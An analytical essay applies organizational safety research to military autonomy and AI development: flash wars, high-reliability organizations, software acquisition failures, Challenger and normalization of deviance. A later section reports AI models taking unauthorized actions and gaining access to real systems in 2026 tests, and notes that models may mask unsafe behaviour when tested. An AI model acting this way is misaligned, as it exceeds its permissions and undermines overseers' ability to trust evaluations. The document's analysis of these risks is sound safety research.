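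Scharre calls the worst outcome of these pressures a "flash war", a conflict that spirals out of human control through unexpected interactions between autonomous systems, or through hacking. An invented example shows how one might start:

1. During a crisis, two navies send armed drones to patrol the same strait under fail-dangerous rules.
2. Jamming cuts the drones' links to their operators.
3. One drone mistakes a harmless turn for an attack and fires.
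4. The other side's drones return fire, as their rules allow, and more drones on both sides register an attack.
5. When the links return, each commander sees losses and a log showing that the enemy fired.

Only the third step involves an error. The rest follows from rules that each navy might reasonably have chosen.

No flash war has happened, and the case for expecting one rests largely on the analogy with the flash crash of 2010. Scharre notes that war is more dangerous than the analogy suggests because it has no regulator who can call a halt, as market regulators can halt trading. But drones run out of ammunition and someone has to send more, whereas a trading program can keep selling, so fighting may be easier to contain in that respect. Machines could start a skirmish in minutes, but turning it into a war would usually take decisions by commanders and politicians. If the first exchange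 threatened weapons they feared losing, such as nuclear missiles, they would have little time to decide.

Military forces can sometimes add slack without becoming less effective. CNA (2018), a US defence research organization, examined measures that international forces in Afghanistan adopted from 2009 to protect civilians, such as watching an area to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. The measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. But a ship under missile attack has much less time to observe before it fires.

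Scharre also asks whether high-reliability methods could solve the problem. His example is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that checks the design, materials and construction of submarines. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when the program began. By 2003 it had lost one more, which the program had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines had far more accidents. UNIDIR argues that a culture of reliability depends on the people who run a system, and autonomous weapons would operate largely without them.

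### Faults built in before the battle

Ding objects that analysts who use either theory usually look at how a military runs a system it already has, although contractors and procurement officials made many of the important choices years earlier. US military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements first and operators try the product near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, leaves hazards undiscovered, and prevents people from fixing the hazards they do find.

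His simplest example is a Patriot that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Patriot's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

The warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that the navy reviewed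 the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

A competing explanation fits normal accident theory. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received readings for a descending plane. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this risk and programmed an alert. The 153-page official investigation contains more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA.

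In 2017, during ordinary operations, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. Its navigation system let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which one controlled each propeller. The navy had replaced mechanical controls with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. In a later survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

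Ding's contrasting case is Kessel Run, an air force software unit that builds its tools in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. Its software planned flights for the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the volume of flights overloaded the program, the team made several repairs within 12 hours while consulting users.

The evidence is strongest for the Vincennes. A congressional watchdog's report criticized the testing of Aegis based on interviews that ended months before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape them. Ding also chose accidents that others had used to illustrate the rival theories. But he does not examine systems built with the waterfall process that had no serious accidents, so his cases can't show how much the process raises the risk. He acknowledges that Kessel Run is one success on one mission. It also made a planning tool rather than a weapon.

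### Two causes that reinforce each other

Ding's and Scharre's accounts mostly explain different parts of the same accidents. Poor development explains why the Patriot identified friendly aircraft so badly, and the speed of missile combat explains why the crew had only a minute to notice the error. Better software would not have given them much more time. Such accidents can also happen without competition, since the McCain faced no enemy.

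The causes also reinforce each other. Ding writes that the way militaries acquire software can lead them to field complex, tightly coupled systems. Military urgency can in turn weaken acquisition. During earlier work on the Patriot, the army went ahead with production because it believed it had to, even though tests had found major problems.

The remedies overlap less. Early trials with operators would probably have exposed the problems with the McCain's touch screens and the missing indicator on the Vincennes, but operators can't report how a rival's secret software will behave. Even tests against simulated enemies can be too easy. In the Aegis trials, crews could work out roughly where and when the threats would appear.

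Frequent updates also leave less time to test each version. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that new capabilities now arrive faster than an acquisition system built around hardware can handle. Ding accepts that continuous updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

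In 2016, UNIDIR considered a stricter approach, an international ban or moratorium that would require anyone who wanted to introduce autonomous weapons to show that the weapons were safe, but it thought the prospects were dim. A country might meet that standard for a weapon that defends a ship against incoming rockets, but it would struggle to do so for one that has to face another country's autonomous weapons, because half of the system under test would belong to the enemy.

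## Whether organizations can run AI with high reliability

Scharre's doubts about high-reliability methods for weapons also apply to other dangerous uses of AI. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that because human organizations deploy all AI systems, the people and the AI in a high-risk use must together work as a high-reliability organization (HRO). He worries that technology magnifies mistakes, as a machine gun lets an angry man hurt far more people than he could with his fists.

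The Navy also provides a precedent, having adopted the practices of high-reliability organizations on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. These practices can teach a crew to question its beliefs, but by Ding's account the Navy also needed to fix the display.

### What the attributes ask of a machine

Dietterich wants engineers to build the five HRO attributes into the AI as well as the staff around it. He gives each attribute only a sentence or two, so it helps to imagine a regional grid operator whose AI system reroutes power when a line fails.

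An organization preoccupied with failure treats a long period without reported problems as a sign that people aren't looking hard enough. An AI system applying the same principle would constantly check its own behaviour, the staff's behaviour and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. For example, an AI managing a power grid would report that it had almost overloaded a transformer, even if nobody lost power.

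HROs resist simple explanations by hiring people with different backgrounds and having them challenge one another. Dietterich's equivalent for AI is to combine different models, so that no single model's error decides the outcome, and to choose actions that limit the worst losses. If demand in one town collapses, one model might infer that a factory has closed and another that a meter has broken.

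Sensitivity to operations depends on a few people who always know what the system is doing and whether its inputs explain its behaviour. They need a good display and an AI whose structure they can understand and whose behaviour they can predict. Commitment to resilience requires practice at improvising. An AI that follows a fixed policy is little help when a storm takes out two power lines that nobody expected to fail together, so Dietterich prefers systems that keep replanning with the staff as conditions change.

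For the fifth attribute he uses an older version of deference to expertise, in which anyone may halt operations and reports of an anomaly go out widely instead of up a fixed chain of command. To take part, an AI system needs to model its own expertise and each operator's so that it can send a problem to the right person. In practice it has to report how uncertain it is, because operators can't tell when to step in if it gives every answer with the same confidence.

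Dietterich also proposes that the AI monitor the team for overconfidence, inattention and complacency, and be able to halt operations when it detects them. Leveson and colleagues' objection to the aircraft carrier example applies here too, since stopping is safe only in systems designed to stop without harm. Halting the grid system in a storm could black out a city, and a monitor that mistook a quiet crew for an inattentive one could cause the blackout by itself. Dietterich reports no trial of this or his other proposals.

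His most practical advice is to keep AI out of settings where the surrounding organization cannot become reliable. The South Wales Police published results from using face recognition at 15 public events. The software led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3 percent of its alerts were wrong. Such a high rate is typical, because police who want to miss nobody have to set a low threshold for an alert. But there were only about 180 alerts per event, so staff could check each one by hand, look for patterns in the errors and keep the warrant list accurate. An officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, can do none of that, so the software could be equally accurate in both settings and still be acceptable in only one.

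### Advice for the companies that build AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the same research to AI developers. They accept Perrow's view that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, and advise companies to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that disasters can happen without competition. In April 1979, a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores after poor maintenance and a procedural failure, and at least 66 people died. In the paper's AI example, which did less harm, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write uplifting text and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and the training ran overnight without anyone stopping it. A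 reversed sign is a component failure, not a normal accident, but an organization sensitive to operations would have had a person or an alarm monitoring the run.

The advice closely follows the practice of high-reliability organizations. Companies should encourage staff to report every mistake and anomaly, look for new kinds of failure, and practice responding to surprises. They should also write response plans, release models to a few users first, and hire outsiders to attack their systems. Before training begins, they should produce positive evidence that their plans are safe. A chief risk officer should review major decisions, and an internal audit team should report directly to the board.

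Hendrycks and colleagues add that HRO practices are "not a panacea" and that companies will have to go beyond them to handle the new risks of AI. They note that nuclear engineers have well-established theory and parts tested to extremes, yet reactors still have accidents. Deep learning has neither the theory nor the reliable parts, and its flaws can stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people, turned out to have a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently.

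### Agents as members of an HRO

Some researchers now apply the five attributes of high-reliability organizations to groups of AI agents, treating the agents as the staff. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, sketch how a team of coding agents could apply each one. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, say their system already has all five. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells software for building AI agents.

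| Attribute | Proposed coding agents | Six Sigma Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Give the highest reward when the whole program runs, and little or none for single steps | Assume that errors will occur, and design to detect them |
| Reluctance to simplify | Run code before accepting a change | Split each task into small steps |
| Sensitivity to operations | Have several agents debate the critical parts of the code | Keep a record of the results of earlier steps |
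| Commitment to resilience | Give one agent the job of finding and fixing bugs | Collect more answers when the first ones disagree |
| Deference to expertise | Let a subordinate agent refuse an unsafe task | Combine several models' answers by vote |

Xian and colleagues present their column as a potential design and do not test it. They do define what a successful test would look like. A principle H helps a system S if it raises the system's average performance R over a set of tasks above what a baseline principle H₀ achieves:

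E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

They also warn that agents cannot simply copy a human organization, because agents often fail to stay in their roles during long exchanges and their debates can turn into echo chambers. One of their translations seems to reverse the original idea. HROs treat small lapses as valuable information, but a reward that depends mainly on the finished program gives an agent little reason to avoid or reveal lapses along the way.

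The Six Sigma Agent takes its name from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. It splits a task into small steps and collects five answers to each step from cheap models made by different companies. It then groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks the majority. If the vote is close, it collects up to 13 answers. Suppose that each answer is wrong 5 percent of the time and that the errors are independent. The vote can fail only if at least three of the five are wrong, which has a probability of

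10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 1,200 errors per million steps, against 50,000 for one model alone.

Patel and colleagues list a defect rate of 3.4 per million, using up to 13 answers, among their experimental results. But they state in an appendix that the defect rates follow directly from the formula, so the rates were calculated rather than measured. They also miscalculated, because the formula gives about 1 per million for 13 answers. To show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, they would need about 880,000 steps in a row without an error. They do not report how many steps the system ran.

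The advertised rate of 3.4 errors per million steps depends on the models making errors independently. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between the errors of different companies' models at about 0.08. In their own formula for correlated errors, this means that the models are all right or all wrong together 8 percent of the time. If each model errs on 5 percent of steps, at least 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004 of the steps go wrong, however many models vote. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate, though still far fewer than one cheap model makes alone. Patel and colleagues claim that the design tolerates a correlation as high as 0.99, but solving their formula for 3.4 errors per million with 13 answers gives a limit of about 0.00005.

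Voting also doesn't replace deference to expertise, because a majority can overrule the member with the most relevant expertise, such as the legal reviewer in Ma and colleagues' contract workflow. Disagreement among the models is still a useful warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' case studies, the models split three to two over how serious a security flaw was, which prompted a human review. This comes close to what Dietterich wants from AI, that it can detect the limits of its own expertise.

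### The conditions behind the original findings

The original high-reliability organizations ran mature technology, put safety first and faced little competition. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* adds a trait from Karl Weick's work, limited trial-and-error learning. An aircraft carrier crew can't experiment to find out which mistakes would sink the ship, so it relies on simulation, training and the study of near misses.

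AI developers understand their products much less well. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, and it called the field "unsettled science".

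Unreliable AI components don't necessarily rule out high reliability. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that HROs sometimes sustain strong safety records with unreliable parts by actively managing the parts' known limitations. This is harder for AI developers because some of their components' limitations are unknown. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that safety-critical fields treat variation as a liability. Flight software, for example, has to respond the same way every time. The paper also finds that more capable AI agents are not automatically more reliable. Developers therefore can't count on the next model to remove the problem.

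Models may also mask unsafe behaviour during a test, a risk that high-reliability engineering largely does not face (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). This makes outside checks more valuable, but none of the ten AI alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external attack test of its main claim. One person coded the sample, and Navaie's upper estimate for the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check is 28 percent.

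Trial and error is harder to avoid for AI developers than for established high-risk industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that older high-risk industries built their safety practices by learning from accidents. Those industries had done much of that learning before anyone studied them as HROs. AI companies are still at an early stage of it, and Stelling and colleagues think some AI accidents could be irreversible, leaving nobody able to learn from them. The 2026 incidents were milder in that Anthropic could study what had happened and change its tests.

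The evidence on competition is mixed. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's revised safety policy lets the company justify a release by comparing the risk it adds with the risk competitors' models already pose. If every company did this, standards could fall across all of them without any company breaking its own rules. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from a later version of its policy, though it published its reasons at length.

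Despite their rivalry, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security goals before returning. These are the actions of an organization that can stop when it finds a fault. But the pauses came after serious incidents and covered only part of the companies' work, and Anthropic argued at the same time for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of the whole industry.

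Some potential deployers of AI, such as air traffic controllers and grid operators, come closer to the original conditions because they already have a public mandate, little competition and long practice at reporting errors. However, an organization that buys a model usually knows less about it than the developer does, and the developer may replace it several times a year. If such an organization adopted AI quickly, it could lose the detailed knowledge of its equipment that helped make it reliable.

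### Adopting the practices one at a time

One reply is that a company can adopt some of the practices without meeting all these conditions. For example, a laboratory can protect staff who report problems even if it barely understands its models, and run emergency drills even if it has fierce rivals. The best evidence of how far companies have adopted such practices comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, some of which correspond closely to HRO practices. Anthropic had the highest total, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

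| Practice | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Searching for risks nobody has identified | Nine scored 0%, and none scored more than 10% |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Seven scored 0%, and the highest score was 50% |
| Senior risk officer | Eight scored 0%, and Anthropic scored 75% |
| Risk awareness in daily work | Eight scored 10% or less, and Nvidia scored 75% |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Four scored 75% or more, and most others 10% or less |
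| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Ten scored 50% or more |

The scores measure companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment was present, not how well it worked, and they warn that practice may be better or worse. Even so, the near absence of any commitment to search for unknown risks is striking, because HROs assume they have failures they have not yet seen.

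The results also support adopting safety practices piecemeal. A company that matched the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would have a governance score of 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking, nuclear power and aviation, but that some methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 percent for protecting staff who raise concerns, and Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage employees from speaking publicly about safety.

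Some companies are also learning from their failures. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic added tests directly for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. The company also publishes periodic reports on its risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited it with revealing mistakes it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not left out the worst.

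The effect of any single practice is unknown because the HRO studies did not measure what each attribute contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors examine whether a company actively looks for hidden faults, as well as whether it has safety policies. Someone can hold a formal post without the authority to change a decision. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's risk officer makes decisions or only advises on them.

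Hendrycks and colleagues describe a fictional company whose risk management consists of little more than a chief risk officer. The officer warns that the next model could help attackers break into critical systems. The other executives reply that competitors do less, and the officer reluctantly signs off. After the release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to get further into a bank's network than anyone before, but the attack fails. The company patches that one weakness, and the executives take the hacker's failure as a sign that their procedures work. When they overrule the officer again, the officer resigns but does not speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement.

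## Known hazards that organizations fail to act on

The executives in Hendrycks and colleagues' fictional company knew about the danger before they released their model. According to a rival to Perrow's account, many real disasters happen this way. Somebody in the organization sees the hazard and reports it, but the organization's structure, incentives and distribution of power keep the warning from changing any decision, so better foresight would not help.

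### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Each of its two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Hot gas leaked through one of the joints. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that engineers had been warning about the joints since 1977.

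In a test that year, pressure inside a booster case made the joint open slightly, although the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and the joint continued to open under pressure.

Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches, and NASA kept flying. In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the seal as having a backup, because the second ring could lose contact as the joint opened. By March 1984 managers justified accepting erosion with an analysis that predicted at most 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still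 sealed. On a flight launched in April 1985, gas eroded a ring in a booster's nozzle by 0.171 inches, and the shuttle flew again. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared the reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard for the next flight.

The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After the coldest flight to that date, at 53°F in January 1985, an 18-page briefing noted that low temperature made leaks past the seal more likely. The version that reached the top level of review was a single chart that did not mention temperature. After the nozzle damage, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, and the manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials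 who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections, and nobody told the officials who made the final decision about the original recommendation or the objections. The Presidential Commission found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call about the launch.

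The managers looked at temperature that night, but they compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and among those the damage seemed unrelated to cold. The commission added the undamaged flights. O-rings were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times.

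The commission's report gave the impression that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken the rules and gambled. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she started from the same belief, because she was looking for a case of organizational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's procedures and found that all three complied. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

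Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch decision to the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard while nothing goes wrong. People who seem in hindsight to have broken a standard believed at the time that they were following it. NASA's original standard was that gas would never reach the O-rings, but over several years the agency came to accept some burning as long as the rings could survive it.

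NASA repeated the pattern after Challenger. Foam insulation struck the shuttle Columbia during its 2003 launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. Vaughan reports in *NASA Revisited* that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper analysis. At a NASA lunch after the investigation, a woman in tears told her, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025).

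### Six unlearned lessons

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and three colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster and others. The title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticized carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates one category from another. Kroll and his colleagues think the AI industry judges safety by scores like this one, although the conditions that lead to disaster are organizational. They describe six lessons that organizations keep failing to learn.

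| Unlearned lesson | A disaster | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | Operators and regulators discounted injuries from the Therac-25 radiation machine because they trusted its design | A model that allocated health care used past spending to measure illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients |
| Incentives work against safety | Business pressure led Boeing to neglect safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward teams for releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
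| Rushing becomes permanent | The submarine USS Scorpion sank after the navy cut safety work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner | Companies release test versions that others come to depend on |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates could hurt it, changed its model's assumptions, and collapsed about two and a half years later | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through their lawyers |
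| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators believed they had followed procedure, but the reactor's parts interacted in ways its designers had not intended | Developers add filters to a model and treat the whole system as safe |
| Organizations push responsibility down to operators | After a fatal Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver | A human reviewer takes the blame for an error made by a model |

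In 2018, an automated Uber test car failed to recognize a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

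The driver may deserve some of the blame, but Uber was relying on a safeguard that was likely to fail, because people who only supervise a machine tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. A nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice can become complacent in the same way. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse misses it, the hospital may blame the nurse, even if the software hid the information needed to notice the mistake.

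The evidence for the AI examples in this list is weaker than the evidence for the earlier disasters. The health care model is a documented case, and Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Kroll and colleagues present most of the other AI examples as patterns that workers in the industry will recognize, but do not estimate how common they are.

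They also warn against trying to fix these problems by installing a safety culture. The sociologist Susan Silbey complained that engineers treat culture like an operating system that an organization can load and run. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot will prevail only if the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a cancelled flight to avoid a crash. Thiokol's engineers could object, and did for months before the Challenger launch, but they had no power to stop it.

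This warning complicates the advice to adopt high-reliability practices one at a time. A company can appoint an official critic, but in experiments, appointed devil's advocates have little effect when everyone knows their dissent is staged. A company can also require documentation for every model and end up with "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase Kroll and colleagues take from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing.

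Their most useful positive example comes from the technology industry itself. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the service has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up the budget, the company delays new features. Executives can often override the rule, but they must then go through a formal review of the decision.

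The rule has force because executives agree to it before they have a particular launch to protect. It also helps that outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues doubt that companies will bind themselves this way when the harm falls on outsiders, and think regulators would then have to apply the pressure.

### Four mechanisms and the 737 MAX

Where Kroll's group considers AI in general, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's concept to the companies that build the most advanced models. From earlier studies of organizational failure they take four mechanisms that encourage drift:

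- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that going ahead is dangerous.
- **False assurance from past success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy** means that the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.
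- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens when regulators become so used to working with an industry that they stop checking its claims themselves.

Their main example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and airlines would avoid costly simulator training if regulators accepted the plane as a variant of the old one. The new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down.

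Boeing first intended its MCAS software to act only in the rare cases when a plane's nose pointed steeply upward. During development, its engineers gave MCAS more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and they judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. The pilots could not override it, and both planes crashed.

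Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the software's good record in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

The Boeing case is strong evidence of weak oversight but a less clear example of normalized deviance. NASA saw O-ring damage on repeated flights and grew used to it, whereas Boeing's drift happened mostly in design decisions, before airlines had flown the aircraft. If Boeing deliberately kept information from regulators or pilots, its conduct was also closer to the misconduct that Vaughan ruled out at NASA.

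Barkett and colleagues find all four mechanisms at AI companies:

| Mechanism | Claimed equivalent at AI companies |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, makes any test that could delay a release unwelcome |
| False assurance | Each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers, product teams and executives work apart, and test findings may reach nobody with the power to act on them |
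| Erosion of oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

They argue that these companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because mechanisms that appeared separately in the past now operate together. But all four were present in the Challenger case. NASA had a slipping launch schedule, a record of safe returns, a one-page chart that left out temperature, and no safety representative on the decisive call.

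The words "deviance" and "erosion" also fit AI imperfectly. NASA had a clear standard for its O-rings and lowered it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature standard, so whatever companies already do becomes the baseline. Independent oversight also can't erode where it has hardly existed. A company that never sets a strict limit may be as dangerous as one that relaxes its limit, but the danger has a different cause, and detecting it takes different evidence.

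NASA's managers never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. But those pauses followed serious incidents, and drift is about how an organization treats small anomalies before anything serious happens.

Barkett and colleagues concede that AI researchers are much more aware of organizational risk than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. But they argue that awareness does not help if the structures that cause drift stay in place, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

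### Studying only the failures

Both papers draw analogies from disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cases because the records were unusually full. They add that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review suggests the pattern is widespread, which makes it harder to use as a warning sign.

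Suppose 1,000 organizations run hazardous technology and ten of them have a disaster. Investigators find normalized deviance in all ten. If half of the other 990 have it too, an organization with normalized deviance has a 2 percent chance of disaster, only twice the average. If one in twenty of the others has it, the chance is about 17 percent. A regulator can't find out which case applies by studying the ten disasters more thoroughly. NASA's managers made a similar mistake on the night before the Challenger launch, when they left out the flights without O-ring damage and missed the effect of the cold.

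Hindsight is less of a problem for Challenger than for many other accidents, because Ray's 1977 report and later memos named the part, how it could fail and the likely result. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". These warnings count against Downer's argument that nothing distinguishes the important warnings from the rest until after the accident. Columbia gives some support to the same point, because NASA lost both shuttles to hazards it had already observed and accepted. It is unknown how many equally specific warnings about other parts of the shuttle never led to an accident.

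### How far this conflicts with Perrow

Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. Perrow would have agreed about both, since they, like most accidents, fall outside his category of system accidents. He blamed such disasters partly on production pressure. According to *Remembering the Shuttle, Forgetting the Loom*, an essay on Challenger, he wrote after the accident of a "habit of courting disaster" in high-risk technology. He also complained that investigators blame operators for the faults of a system, which is close to the idea of a moral crumple zone.

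The lesson that safe components do not make a safe system comes partly from Perrow. It fits poorly with the claim that people knew about the hazards beforehand, because if parts that all work as specified combine in a way nobody expected, there may be no warning for managers to ignore. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of such a combination, which makes the accident look more like a system accident than Perrow thought it was.

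Barkett and colleagues disagree with Perrow about Three Mile Island, his model case, which they also attribute to staff who had grown used to handling anomalies informally. The two accounts also differ on how many accidents organizations can prevent. If most disasters follow specific warnings, organizations could prevent many of them by letting those warnings stop a project. Perrow thought that some accidents would still happen in complex, tightly coupled systems even under the best management, so society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems.

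Vaughan's findings make this second disagreement smaller than it looks. She found that competent people at NASA followed their procedures and still drifted into the Challenger disaster, and the agency drifted again before the loss of Columbia, after the reforms that followed Challenger. Someone who accepts her account could reach Perrow's conclusion by a different route, reasoning that where a single accident would be catastrophic, it may be unwise to rely on any organization to keep noticing its own drift.

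### Records that would test the claim

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution conceptual and propose ways to test it. One is to trace how companies revise their published safety policies and compare the dates of the revisions with those of competitors' releases and safety incidents. If companies are normalizing deviance, the revisions should loosen the rules and add more clauses that adjust them to what competitors do. If companies are learning, the revisions should clarify or tighten limits in response to new safety information.

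Among the changes so far, Google DeepMind's clause about the risk of competitors' models and Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally fit the first pattern, while the tests that Anthropic added after its 2026 incidents fit the second. The two patterns can be hard to tell apart. After NASA had accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, hot-gas tests indicated that an O-ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Mulloy cited that result as proof of a wide margin. A researcher coding NASA's documents might have counted his argument as learning because it rested on new safety data.

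For their other test, Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether the public statements of people who left AI companies agree, including those of former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. But people who resign over safety are more likely to have seen problems than those who stay, and former colleagues may have formed their views together. Researchers would also need to interview current staff, including those who think the company's decisions were sound.

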